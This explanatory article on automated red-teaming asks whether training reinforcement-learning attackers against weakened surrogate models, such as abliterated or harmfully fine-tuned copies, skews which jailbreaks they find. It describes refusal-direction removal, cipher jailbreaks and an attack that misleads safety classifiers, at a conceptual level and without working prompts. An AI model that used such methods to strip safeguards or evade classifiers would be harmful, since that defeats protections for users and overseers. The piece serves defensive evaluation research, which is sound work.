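# Do weakened surrogate targets distort what automated red-team attackers learn to find?

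## Why are attackers trained on weakened targets at all?

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Attacks on large language models are pieces of text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons, and to ignore instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page or e-mail. A prompt that gets a prohibited answer anyway is called a jailbreak, and a planted instruction that diverts the model from its user's task is called a prompt injection. Searching for both by hand is slow, so developers now give part of the work to a second language model.

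In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe a setup that much later work shares. One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt, and the model under test, the target, responds. A judge, usually another model or a small program, scores whether the response is one the target should not have given. The attacker learns from these scores by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce the kinds of prompts that scored well.

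If a target is so good at refusing that every attempt fails, every score is zero, and the attacker gets no information about what to try next. Many teams therefore let the attacker practise on an easier model, called a surrogate target, before or alongside the real one. Often the surrogate is a copy of the real target that they have deliberately made less likely to refuse. This can get the attacker started, but it may also teach it the surrogate's weaknesses instead of the real target's. A developer who relies on the results will then fix the wrong problems.

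### One training step

A step begins with a goal, such as one behaviour from the developer's list of prohibited behaviours. The attacker writes a group of different prompts for that goal. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used groups of 64 when training an attacker on a single behaviour. The target answers each prompt once, and the judge scores each answer. The judge in *Discovering Jailbreaks* gave marks from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which studied prompt injection, used 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge need not be a language model, and *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) lists deterministic checks among its scorers.

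The training procedure then compares the attempts with one another. Many recent attackers learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that came out of work on mathematical reasoning, or through a variant of it. GRPO gives every attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards in the group spread around their average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two prompts out of eight succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training changes only the attacker, not the target or the judge. An older method, PPO, needs another trained model to estimate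 the expected reward. As *PISmith* (2026) points out, GRPO doesn't need this model because it uses the group's average instead.

Each attempt is scored relative to its group, so a success counts for more when it is rare. One success among 64 attempts has an advantage of about +7.9, compared with +1 for each success in an evenly split group. The total update is still smaller when there is only one success, because it depends on a single successful prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the update equals the contrast between the successful and failed attempts multiplied by the group's standard deviation. That multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, about 0.12 for one success in 64, and zero when all attempts succeed or all fail.

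### Why a robust target stops the learning

Yin and colleagues call a group informative if it holds at least one success and at least one failure. Let *s* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and *K* the number of attempts in the group. All of them fail with probability (1 − *s*)^*K* and all of them succeed with probability *s*^*K*, so the chance of an informative group is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

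With *K* = 64 and a success rate of one in twenty (*s* = 0.05), about 96% of groups are informative. This share falls to 47% at one in a hundred, 6% at one in a thousand, and about 0.6% at one in ten thousand. At the lowest rate, the attacker has to write an average of about ten thousand prompts for each success, and the target and judge have to process them all. Increasing the group size to 640 makes each group more likely to contain a success, but it also requires ten times as many attempts per group, and the average number of attempts per success is still 1/*s*.

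The same arithmetic applies wherever people train models this way, so a model must sometimes succeed at the start in order to learn. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model learning school mathematics. Under its first prompt, the model answered 0.08% of questions correctly. At that rate, all eight answers in a group were wrong with probability 0.994, so almost no group provided a training signal. A different prompt raised the success rate on the same questions to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then provided a signal.

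In red-teaming, *Learning to Inject* (2026) calls the scarcity of rewards "the central obstacle", and against the best-defended models an attacker can get no reward at all. When Yin and colleagues trained an attacker directly against two recent OpenAI models, it ended with no successes, even with ten tries per test case. A graded judge does not necessarily help, because under a strict rubric every refusal gets the same score of zero. The reward also often includes secondary terms, for variety or natural wording. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn in *AUTO-RT* that once nearly every verdict is "safe", these terms dominate and the attacker drifts away from attacking.

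Some remedies leave the target unchanged. *Learning to Inject* uses a feedback model to compare each new attempt with the best one so far. This provides a usable reward during long stretches of failure, but the reward then depends on how the feedback model scores progress rather than on the target's behaviour. *PISmith* keeps the attacker's output varied while successes are scarce and gives the rare successes extra weight. This method works only if there are some successes, and Yin and colleagues used it in their direct runs, which failed.

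Direct training can still work. The formula applies to each goal separately, and a few easy goals in the mix can keep an attacker learning until it is good enough for the hard ones. On one open-weight model, Burzyński and colleagues found that an attacker trained directly on eight hazardous-chemistry requests together did about as well on unseen requests as one trained through weakened copies. The case for a surrogate is strongest for hand-picked hard requests taken one at a time, where direct training mostly failed.

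### What testers use as a surrogate

The simplest surrogate is a copy of the real target, fine-tuned (trained a little further) on examples of harmful answers. Liu and colleagues made such a copy and added the result of attacking it to the attacker's reward. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) describes three copies fine-tuned on different amounts of toxic data and used as targets from weakest to strongest.

A similar kind of weakened target is a copy of the model with its refusals partly removed. Burzyński and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the model's weights, on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The training data is much the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers, but testers can adjust the adapter's strength. They can apply it at full strength, at three fifths, or not at all, and refusals return gradually as they reduce it.

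Testers can also weaken a model without changing its weights, by steering it through its context. They write a compliant opening to the model's reasoning or answer and let the model continue. Some methods that sample from a steered copy then correct the reward to account for how unlikely the real target would have been to give the same response.

All of these methods need more access than an ordinary customer has. Changing the weights requires having them, and steering requires at least the ability to write part of the model's output. Testers who can only send prompts to a commercial model therefore use a separate, weaker model instead. RL-Hammer, an attack method from 2025, trains its attacker jointly on an undefended model and a defended one, while Yin and colleagues trained theirs on a sequence of increasingly robust models. A separate model may differ from the real target in far more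 than how readily it refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attacks found against one model do not always work on others.

The formula for informative groups is symmetrical, so with a pass-or-fail judge, a target that complies with 9,999 of 10,000 attacks provides as little training signal as one that refuses 9,999. A useful surrogate falls somewhere between these extremes. It has to get harder to attack as the attacker improves, or almost every attack will succeed and the signal will again be too weak. This is why several of the methods use a sequence of targets.

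### What the surrogate could change

Training an attacker on a weakened target can work in three senses. The attacker may still find some attack that succeeds on the real target. It may find the same attacks that an equally thorough search of the real target would have found. It may also produce those attacks in similar proportions, which finding them all doesn't guarantee. The second sense concerns the attack set, meaning which attacks work, and the third concerns the attack distribution, meaning how often the attacker produces each.

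An invented example shows how much results on the two models can differ. Suppose attacks fall into three families, each with its own strategy: role-play, false authority, and disguised text, which alters the form of the request. On the real target, they succeed in 2%, 6% and 4% of attempts, respectively. On the weakened copy, role-play succeeds in 90% of attempts and false authority in 60%, but disguised text never succeeds. Plain requests fail on both models. An untrained attacker writes almost nothing but plain requests, and each family makes up only one in five hundred of its prompts.

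At first, only about 1.5% of groups of 64 are informative against the real target, compared with 17% against the weakened copy, so training on the copy can start. Role-play and false authority both score far above the group average and become more common. Disguised text always fails, so it has a negative advantage in every informative group, and training teaches the attacker to stop using it. Once the average success rate on the copy passes 60%, false authority also falls below average and starts to become less common. Suppose the testers stop when the attacker writes 80% role-play and 20% false authority, then make 3,000 attempts on the real target. The table compares the result with three other ways of using 3,000 attempts.

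| How the attempts were chosen | Role-play successes | False-authority successes | Disguised-text successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts from each family | 20 | 60 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Attacker trained on the weakened copy | 48 | 36 | 0 | 2.8% |
| The same, but with 5% disguised text kept in | 45 | 36 | 6 | 2.9% |
| Attacker trained on the real target until one family is left | 0 | 180 | 0 | 6.0% |

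Training on the surrogate raises the attacker's success rate to 2.8% of attempts, over a hundred times the untrained rate. But the trained attacker misses disguised text entirely, a family that accounts for a third of the successes in the even search. If the testers manage to keep a little disguised text in the mix, the attacker succeeds with all three families, but role-play makes up 52% of the successes instead of 17%. A developer who used those successes as training data, or to rank repairs, would put most of the effort into the real target's smallest weakness.

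Most papers lead with the attack success rate, which is nearly the same in the second and third rows and highest in the last row, where the attacker has only one strategy. An attacker can settle on a few strategies even without a surrogate, a failure known as mode collapse. Beutel and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning tends to produce nearly identical successful attacks or a small set of tactics. Finding that a surrogate-trained attacker uses few strategies therefore does not show that the surrogate caused it. The natural comparison is with an attacker trained only on the real target, but that attacker has usually learned nothing in the cases where surrogates are most needed.

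## Which attacks does weakening a model hide, and which does it invent?

Testers can work out much of what a surrogate will miss by comparing the attacks that work on it with those that work on the real target, without training a second attacker. Shared attacks, which work on both, are the useful ones. Attacks that work only on the surrogate waste effort, because the attacker learns them and they then fail on the real target. An attacker that trains on the surrogate gets no reward for target-only attacks, which work only on the real target.

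Nesting is the assumption that every prompt that works on the target also works on the surrogate. Liu and colleagues drew it that way in a diagram for AUTO-RT, but they wrote that prompts that failed on the weakened copy also failed on the real target only "in most cases". Their simplified reward ignores the exceptions, so a prompt that fails on the copy scores zero even if it works on the real target. They knew that exceptions existed, since they chose among copies using the First Inverse Rate, a statistic that counts prompts that work on one copy and fail on a more heavily weakened one.

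Nesting is easier to defend for goals than for individual prompts. Burzyński and colleagues picked four hazardous-chemistry requests that produced no success in about 5,100 attempts each on one real target. On the weakened copy, the estimated chance of at least one success in 16 attempts was between 0.888 and 0.993. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a small Llama model, then tried to recover it. For the best model from each method, tampering with weights or internal activations recovered more of it than the best of five prompt attacks did. In one case, prompts raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 26% to 28%, while tampering raised it to 66%.

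So if the real target can be prompted to produce something, a weakened copy usually can be too. But an attacker produces prompts, and these success rates don't show how many individual prompts work on the real target and fail on the copy.

### Why one prompt scores differently on two models

For an attack on a deployed system to succeed, any filters around the model must let it through, the model must comply, and the answer must be good enough for the judge. Let *e*, *c* and *a* be the chances of these steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. Then

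success on the deployed system = *e* × *c* × *a*

An ideal weakened copy has no filters and never refuses, so *e* and *c* are both 1 and only the quality of the answer matters. The copy's *a* may be lower if weakening damaged the copy. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Attack | Passes filters (*e*) | Model complies (*c*) | Good answer (*a*) | Success on deployed system | Success on copy |
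|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, detailed request | 20% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Role-play | 20% | 30% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Role-play plus text that confuses the filter | 95% | 30% | 80% | 23% | 80% |
| Cipher that the copy can no longer read | 90% | 50% | 60% | 27% | 0% |

The attacks rank in nearly the reverse order on the copy. Only the cipher violates nesting, but an attacker trained on this copy would gain little from writing anything except plain requests.

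### A model that complies with everything

On a copy that never refuses, the attacker earns reward by asking for the right thing clearly and in detail. Disguising the request to avoid a refusal earns nothing extra, and it lowers the reward if it makes the answer worse.

Disguising a request often makes the answer worse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a test of 37 jailbreaks on 313 prohibited requests. The researchers measured how often each jailbreak stopped three safety-trained models from refusing, then ran the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its safety behaviour. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to get the poorest answers from Dolphin. An attacker rewarded for the quality of Dolphin's answers would therefore tend to learn jailbreaks that are worse at overcoming refusals. Dolphin was not a copy of any of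 the other three models, so some of the pattern may come from differences between models. But the same jailbreaks also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions, where refusal plays no part.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, so that they could mark the jailbroken answers right or wrong. The "tax" is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost when a jailbreak gets it to answer. Filling the prompt with example dialogues barely reduced accuracy, while an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the question reduced it by up to 92% in mathematics. If a copy answered everything and lost the same 92% of its accuracy, the rewriting attack would earn 8% of the reward for asking the question directly.

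The same change appears in a training run that Burzyński and colleagues inspected. Against the more weakened copies, the attacker wrote overtly adversarial scenarios. Only as refusals returned did it move to the academic and teaching scenarios that succeeded. It kept asking for detailed technical answers, as it had with the weak copies. This is a single run, and it was chosen because it succeeded.

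### What weakening does to ability

A copy that answers badly is a different problem from a copy that answers everything. The most common way to remove refusals goes back to Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose experiments on 13 chat models Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, summarises. They averaged a model's internal activations over harmful prompts, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and found that the resulting direction largely controlled refusal. Adding it made models refuse, and removing it stopped them. To make the change permanent, an editor alters each relevant weight matrix *W*:

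*W*′ = *W* − α *r* *r*ᵀ *W*

Here *r* is the unit-length refusal direction, and α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1, the matrix's output has no component along *r*. Practitioners call this abliteration. The estimated direction also carries other information, so the edit affects more than refusal.

The damage varies widely. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four tools on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Scores in school mathematics changed by +1.51 to −18.81 percentage points, depending on the tool and the model. In the 2026 study, which covers 42 edited versions of ten models, the average change over five benchmarks ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points, although one model lost 13.2 points on a single coding test. The edited models still refused 31.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 80.2% for the originals, so real copies fall well short of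 the ideal one. On the two smallest models, repeating an edit with a different random seed changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points, so two teams that follow the same recipe can end up with noticeably different surrogates.

Weakening seems to do more damage to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed the refusal direction from four of them. This typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30% of their original value, and it suppressed refusals less reliably than in ordinary chat models.

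Fine-tuning on harmful answers can do less damage to a model's general abilities. In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned commercial models on 100 harmful examples mixed with 4,900 harmless ones, a low enough share of harmful data to pass some providers' screening. Three OpenAI models kept their scores on a broad knowledge test when the harmful examples had a jailbreak attached, but a fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, lost accuracy under every type of fine-tuning tested.

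Weakening can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports that edited models, given the same market evidence as the originals, bet on a rise 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often. The edit made Gemma models less confident and Qwen models more confident. An attack that relies on persuasion might therefore work differently on the copy, though betting on markets differs considerably from being persuaded to give a prohibited answer. A mismatch in numerical compression and an outdated chat format also produced two false results, which the researchers caught. Testers could introduce the same errors by running a copy and its original under different settings.

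Lost ability matters most for attacks that require a capable model. Wei and colleagues (2023) gave two explanations for why jailbreaks work. In one, the attack puts the model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to be safe. In the other, mismatched generalization, the model's abilities extend further than its safety training. For example, the model may understand a cipher or a rare language in which it never learned to refuse. This second kind of attack works only if the model can read the request and answer it.

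*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) shows that an attack can fail when the target is too weak to follow it. The attack teaches the target an invented cipher within the prompt and then converses in it. On smaller models, success first rose as the cipher got harder, then fell to zero as the models began to produce nonsense. When the attacker had six tries, the peak success rate was higher on the more capable model within a family. With more tries, this pattern held for the Claude models but not for the GPT-4o models. On 320 harmful requests, the attack succeeded for 86.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 82.1% with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, but for 59.1% with GPT-4o and 64.1% with GPT-4o mini.

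Newer models show a larger gap, at least in the quality of their answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Nikolić and colleagues did not find that larger Llama models lost less accuracy, so the trend may depend on the models or on the many ciphers in the newer collection. More capable models are generally harder to attack, although ciphers are an exception. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) covers more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, and attacks succeeded less often as the target's capability rose.

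Nesting breaks only if an attack does better on the deployed system than on a fully compliant copy, which requires the copy's *a* to fall below the deployed system's *e* × *c* × *a*. Suppose the deployed system has no filters and complies with an attack 5% of the time. The copy would then have to lose more than 95% of its ability to answer that prompt. The largest loss in mathematics in Young's 2025 comparison was 26.5% of the original score, far less than that. Ordinary damage should therefore change the ranking of attacks without hiding any of them completely. Attacks that use ciphers are at greater risk of being hidden, because a model tends to read a cipher either almost fully or hardly at all.

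The right test would run the same working cipher attacks on a model and on its own weakened copy. Murphy and colleagues ran a similar test, trying ciphers and rare languages on models before and after harmful fine-tuning. But they mainly compared each method's average score, which can rise even while some prompts stop working. The gap between Haiku and Opus is much larger than the damage from a careful edit, so the danger is greater for testers who use a separate, weaker model than for those who can weaken a copy.

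### Weaknesses that come with hardening

Training a model to resist attacks could give it new weaknesses, and weakening the model might remove them. A weakened copy of the model keeps any of these weaknesses that the weakening doesn't affect, but a separate weaker model never had the training that could create them.

For jailbreaks, this rarely produces an attack that works only on the target. Suppose extra training teaches the target to defer to anything that looks like official policy, and an attacker learns to forge such text. The forged policy would also get an answer from the weakened copy, but it would have no advantage over a plain request, because the copy answers those too.

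Nesting is more likely to fail when the attacker wants something other than a prohibited answer. For example, someone could plant text in a document to make an assistant refuse to summarise it for its user. This attack exploits the model's caution, which weakening reduces. In Young's 2026 study, refusals of 350 harmless prompts fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models. Young didn't test attacks of this kind, but a copy that rarely refuses is a poor target for finding them.

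A result from Liu and colleagues may show a problem for jailbreaks too. They used a weakened copy of R2D2, a model with extra training against attacks, to help train an attacker. That attacker reached a 12.45% success rate, averaged over its 100 best strategies, while an untrained attacker that only imitated four examples reached 27.18%. The copy may have led the trained attacker away from R2D2's particular weaknesses. But an attacker trained by reinforcement learning without any copy did even worse, at 8.60%, so the training method itself could be the cause.

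### Safeguards outside the model

Companies often place classifiers around a model to block harmful requests and answers. A weakened copy of the model alone has none of them.

Zhu and colleagues measured the difference with 25 harmful biology prompts and the classifiers that Anthropic uses on three of its models. Most of their jailbreaks almost never got past the classifiers. For anyone testing the whole system, these attacks are surrogate-only, however well they work on the bare model. One automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got past the classifiers in 92–100% of cases and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. It adds text before the request to mislead the classifier, and the researchers suspect that the model ignores this text. On a copy without classifiers, the added text would not change the reward, so training would not push an attacker to discover it.

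A classifier that only blocks things can't create a target-only attack, but it can make missed cipher attacks matter more, because ciphers are what a damaged copy is most likely to miss and some guards are bad at stopping them. In the bijection study, the attack beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73.8% of the time without a guard. Using GPT-4o mini as a guard lowered this by only 9 percentage points, and using a second copy of Sonnet lowered it by 10. Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly every attack but also blocked 96% of harmless requests. Testers who have the deployed classifiers can at least run them in front of the copy, which makes *e* count in the reward again.

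### Missing attacks and wrong proportions

Two of these mechanisms can make an attack that works on the real system fail on the surrogate. The surrogate may have lost an ability that the attack needs, or a caution that the attack exploits. Every jailbreak still works on a surrogate that complies with everything or lacks the system's classifiers, but testing on that surrogate ranks the jailbreaks incorrectly.

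Attack rankings can differ considerably even between closely related models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), single-attempt persuasion succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 0.42% on Fable 5, and the strongest attack family varied by target. An earlier release may therefore be a poor surrogate for its successor, even if it hasn't been weakened.

A wrong ranking can also cause testers to miss an attack. If training on the copy reduces a family to one in 10,000 of the attacker's prompts, it has only a 26% chance of appearing in 3,000 attempts on the real target, and it must then also succeed. Testers can guard against this by rewarding variety, because the attack still receives some reward on the copy. An attack that works only on the real target receives none, however long the training lasts, so testers can find it only through attempts on the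 real target.

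## When does a surrogate reward leave the best attacks unchanged?

Testers can score each prompt on both the weakened copy and the real target, then add the results. The attacker then gets some reward for beating the copy and more for beating the real target too. Researchers call this kind of added reward "shaping", and they have known since the 1990s that it can change what a learner ends up doing. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

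### Potential-based shaping

A learner of this kind moves between states by taking actions, and its policy is its rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward *k* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*k*. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that is always safe. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. For each move from *s* to *s*′, the learner receives

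*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The best policies are the same with or without this bonus, whatever potentials the designer chooses. If the potential rises as the cyclist nears the goal, the cyclist gains reward by approaching and loses reward by retreating, so circling no longer earns extra reward.

The proof adds up the bonuses along a path through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

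The γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels the same term in the second, γ²Φ(*s*₂) cancels in the next pair, and so on. This pattern is known as telescoping. After *N* steps, only the two ends remain:

total bonus = γ^*N* Φ(*s*_*N*) − Φ(*s*₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect how the policies rank. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

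Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any other form of bonus may make a worse policy look best "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also harmless.) In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions that this result does not rule out other bonuses. No other form is safe in every environment, so a different bonus must be justified for the environment where it is used.

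### Why the final potential must be zero

Many tasks end after a few steps, and then the term γ^*N* Φ(*s*_*N*) doesn't vanish. It depends on where the learner finishes, and so on its actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, one worth 100 points with a potential of 10 and the other worth nothing with a potential of 1,000. Starting from a state with potential zero, the learner gets 100 + 10γ for reaching the valuable goal and 1,000γ for reaching the worthless one, so it prefers the worthless goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

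Grześ's solution is to set the potential of each episode's final state to zero. The learner then loses any bonus it has built up when it makes its last move. Dropping the bonus for the last move isn't enough, because the states just before the two goals could have equally misleading potentials.

### When the whole prompt is one action

Ng and colleagues were not writing about language models, and the application to attackers that follows is a new derivation, not a published result. Treat the goal given to the attacker as the starting state and the complete prompt as its only action. The episode ends once the judge has scored the response. Since the final potential is zero, the bonus is

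*F* = γ × 0 − Φ(goal) = −Φ(goal)

Every prompt written for the same goal gets this same bonus. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so the bonus cancels, and it doesn't change the standard deviation either. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) notes that some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The bonus cancels in those too. If every attempt against the real target fails, every advantage is still zero with the bonus.

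Testers could make the bonus differ between prompts by treating each finished prompt as a separate final state and using the weakened copy's verdict as its potential. But a prompt that fails on the real target could then outscore one that works, which is the mistake in Grześ's example. Replacing the surrogate during training doesn't help. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows potentials to change as the learner improves, but the final potential still can't depend on the learner's last action.

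The same conflict between safety and usefulness appears in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023). If a task rewards only reaching a goal, a final potential of zero gives all failed attempts the same return. The paper keeps non-zero final potentials to speed up learning, giving up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged.

Potential-based shaping could still help an attacker that learns one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The potential of a half-written prompt could be the estimated chance that the finished prompt will work on the weakened copy. The attacker would gain reward for promising tokens and lose it again at the end. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that this kind of shaping has the same effect on several learning algorithms as using the potentials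 as their initial estimates of future reward. The copy would provide a first guess, which experience with the real target could correct. PPO estimates future reward during an episode and might benefit similarly, although Wiewiora's proof doesn't cover large neural networks. GRPO normally gives the whole prompt one score, and the total bonus in that score is again −Φ(goal).

More permissive theorems don't solve the problem when a whole prompt counts as one action. Bahrpeyma describes Generalized Reward Matching, which allows more kinds of bonuses if every bonus is subtracted again by the end of the episode. With only one action, the bonus would be added and subtracted in the same step. The method in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) adjusts the bonus so that actions that do worse on the true reward can't overtake better ones. To apply it, testers would need to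 estimate how well each prompt works on the real target, and they can't do that while every attempt fails.

A surrogate bonus that helps GRPO must therefore depend on the finished prompt, so the theorem does not cover it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward they used in AUTO-RT is of this kind. Any guarantee for such a reward must rest on assumptions about the two models.

### Prompts that always work or always fail

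Suppose each prompt either always works on a model or never does. Let *R*_target and *R*_weakened be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let λ be a positive weight on the surrogate's score. The table gives the total reward under three rules.

| Where the prompt works | *R*_target + *R*_weakened | *R*_target + λ*R*_weakened | Surrogate counts only if the real target refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 2 | 1 + λ | 1 |
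| Real target only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weakened copy only | 1 | λ | λ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under nesting, no prompt works only on the real target. So if at least one attack works on the real target, the highest reward goes to exactly the prompts that work there. This holds for the plain sum and for any positive λ, and it follows from the definitions without any theorem about shaping.

Both assumptions are necessary. If nothing works on the real target, the attacker can do no better than beat the copy alone. Its reward would rise during training even though it had found no real vulnerability, so testers should track the scores on the target and the copy separately. If nesting fails, an attack that works only on the target earns less reward than any attack that works on both, however small λ is.

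The rule in the last column avoids the second problem. It counts the copy's verdict only when the real target has refused, with λ below 1. All attacks that work on the real target then earn the same reward, whether or not they work on the copy. But this rule doesn't help the attacker find target-only attacks, because it gives no partial credit for moving towards them.

### Prompts that work some of the time

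Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that prompt *x* succeeds on the real target and *p*′(*x*) the chance that it succeeds on the weakened copy. The average reward for the prompt is *p*(*x*) + λ*p*′(*x*). Take two invented attacks and set λ to 1:

| Attack | Real target (*p*) | Weakened copy (*p*′) | Average reward |
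|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

B gets the higher reward although A works three times as often on the real target. Nesting, in the natural sense for probabilities, doesn't prevent this error, because both attacks are already more likely to work on the copy than on the real target. The ranking depends on how far the copy favours one attack over the other. A's success probability is 0.20 higher than B's on the real target and 0.45 lower on the copy, so A gets the higher reward only if λ is below 0.20 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.44.

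The rule that counts success on the copy only after the real target refuses does slightly worse here. If successes on the two models are independent, the average reward is *p* + λ(1 − *p*)*p*′, and A gets a higher average reward than B only if λ is below about 0.40. A succeeds more often on the real target, so it has fewer chances to earn the bonus.

The loss has a limit. Let *x** be the best attack on the real target and *x*ₛ the attack with the highest combined reward. By definition, *x*ₛ scores at least as well as *x** on the combined reward:

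*p*(*x*ₛ) + λ*p*′(*x*ₛ) ≥ *p*(*x**) + λ*p*′(*x**)

Rearranging gives

*p*(*x**) − *p*(*x*ₛ) ≤ λ[*p*′(*x*ₛ) − *p*′(*x**)]

The left side of the inequality is the success rate lost on the real target. This loss is at most λ times the difference between the two attacks' success rates on the copy, and since *p*′ lies between 0 and 1, it is at most λ. For A and B with λ = 1, the loss is 0.20 and the bound is 0.45. If *x** scores at least as high on the copy as every other attack, the loss is zero. The inequality is another short derivation, not a published result, and it also applies to graded judges if *p* and *p*′ stand for average scores.

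The bound doesn't help much with the best-defended targets. If the best attack works 30% of the time, a λ of 0.1 ensures that the chosen attack works at least 20% of the time. If the best attack works 2% of the time, the same λ allows the chosen attack to fail every time. For example, if plain requests and role-play were the only options in the earlier table of attacks on a filtered system, and λ were 1, the attacker would earn the most reward by writing plain requests, which never work on the deployed system. Role-play would earn more only if λ were below about one half.

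In principle, testers can also use the bound to work out how much they might have missed. If A had the highest combined reward with λ = 0.1, no prompt could succeed on the real target more than 35% of the time, because 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.35. But this holds only if training found the prompt with the highest combined reward of all possible prompts, and testers have no practical way to check that.

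### How the weight acts during training

A small λ limits the loss but doesn't necessarily weaken the learning signal. In a group with no success on the real target, every reward is either λ or zero. Standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Both are proportional to λ, so λ cancels. *GDPO* (2026) reports the same effect for sums of rewards in general, so a group with totals of 0 and 2 gives the same advantages as one with totals of 0 and 1. Until the attacker first beats the real target, a weight of 0.01 therefore trains it to attack the copy as strongly as a weight of 1.

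The weight λ begins to matter once a prompt works on the real target. Suppose that, in a group of 64 prompts, one works on both the target and the copy, 31 work only on the copy and 32 fail on both. With λ = 1, the prompt that works on both has an advantage of about 2.8, compared with 0.9 for each prompt that works only on the copy. With λ = 0.1, the advantages are about 7.4 and 0.25, a ratio of 30 to 1, but the advantages of the 31 copy-only prompts still add up to slightly more than that of the prompt that works on both.

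Testers could also gradually reduce λ to zero during training, which would bring the bound to zero too. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes an earlier method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, that reduces its bonus this way so that the true reward alone determines the best policy by the end. This guarantees that the final objective is correct, but the attacker may still not reach its optimum. An attacker that has stopped writing a certain kind of prompt by the time λ reaches zero may never sample that kind again, and one that has never beaten the real target loses its learning signal.

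### What happens to the proportions

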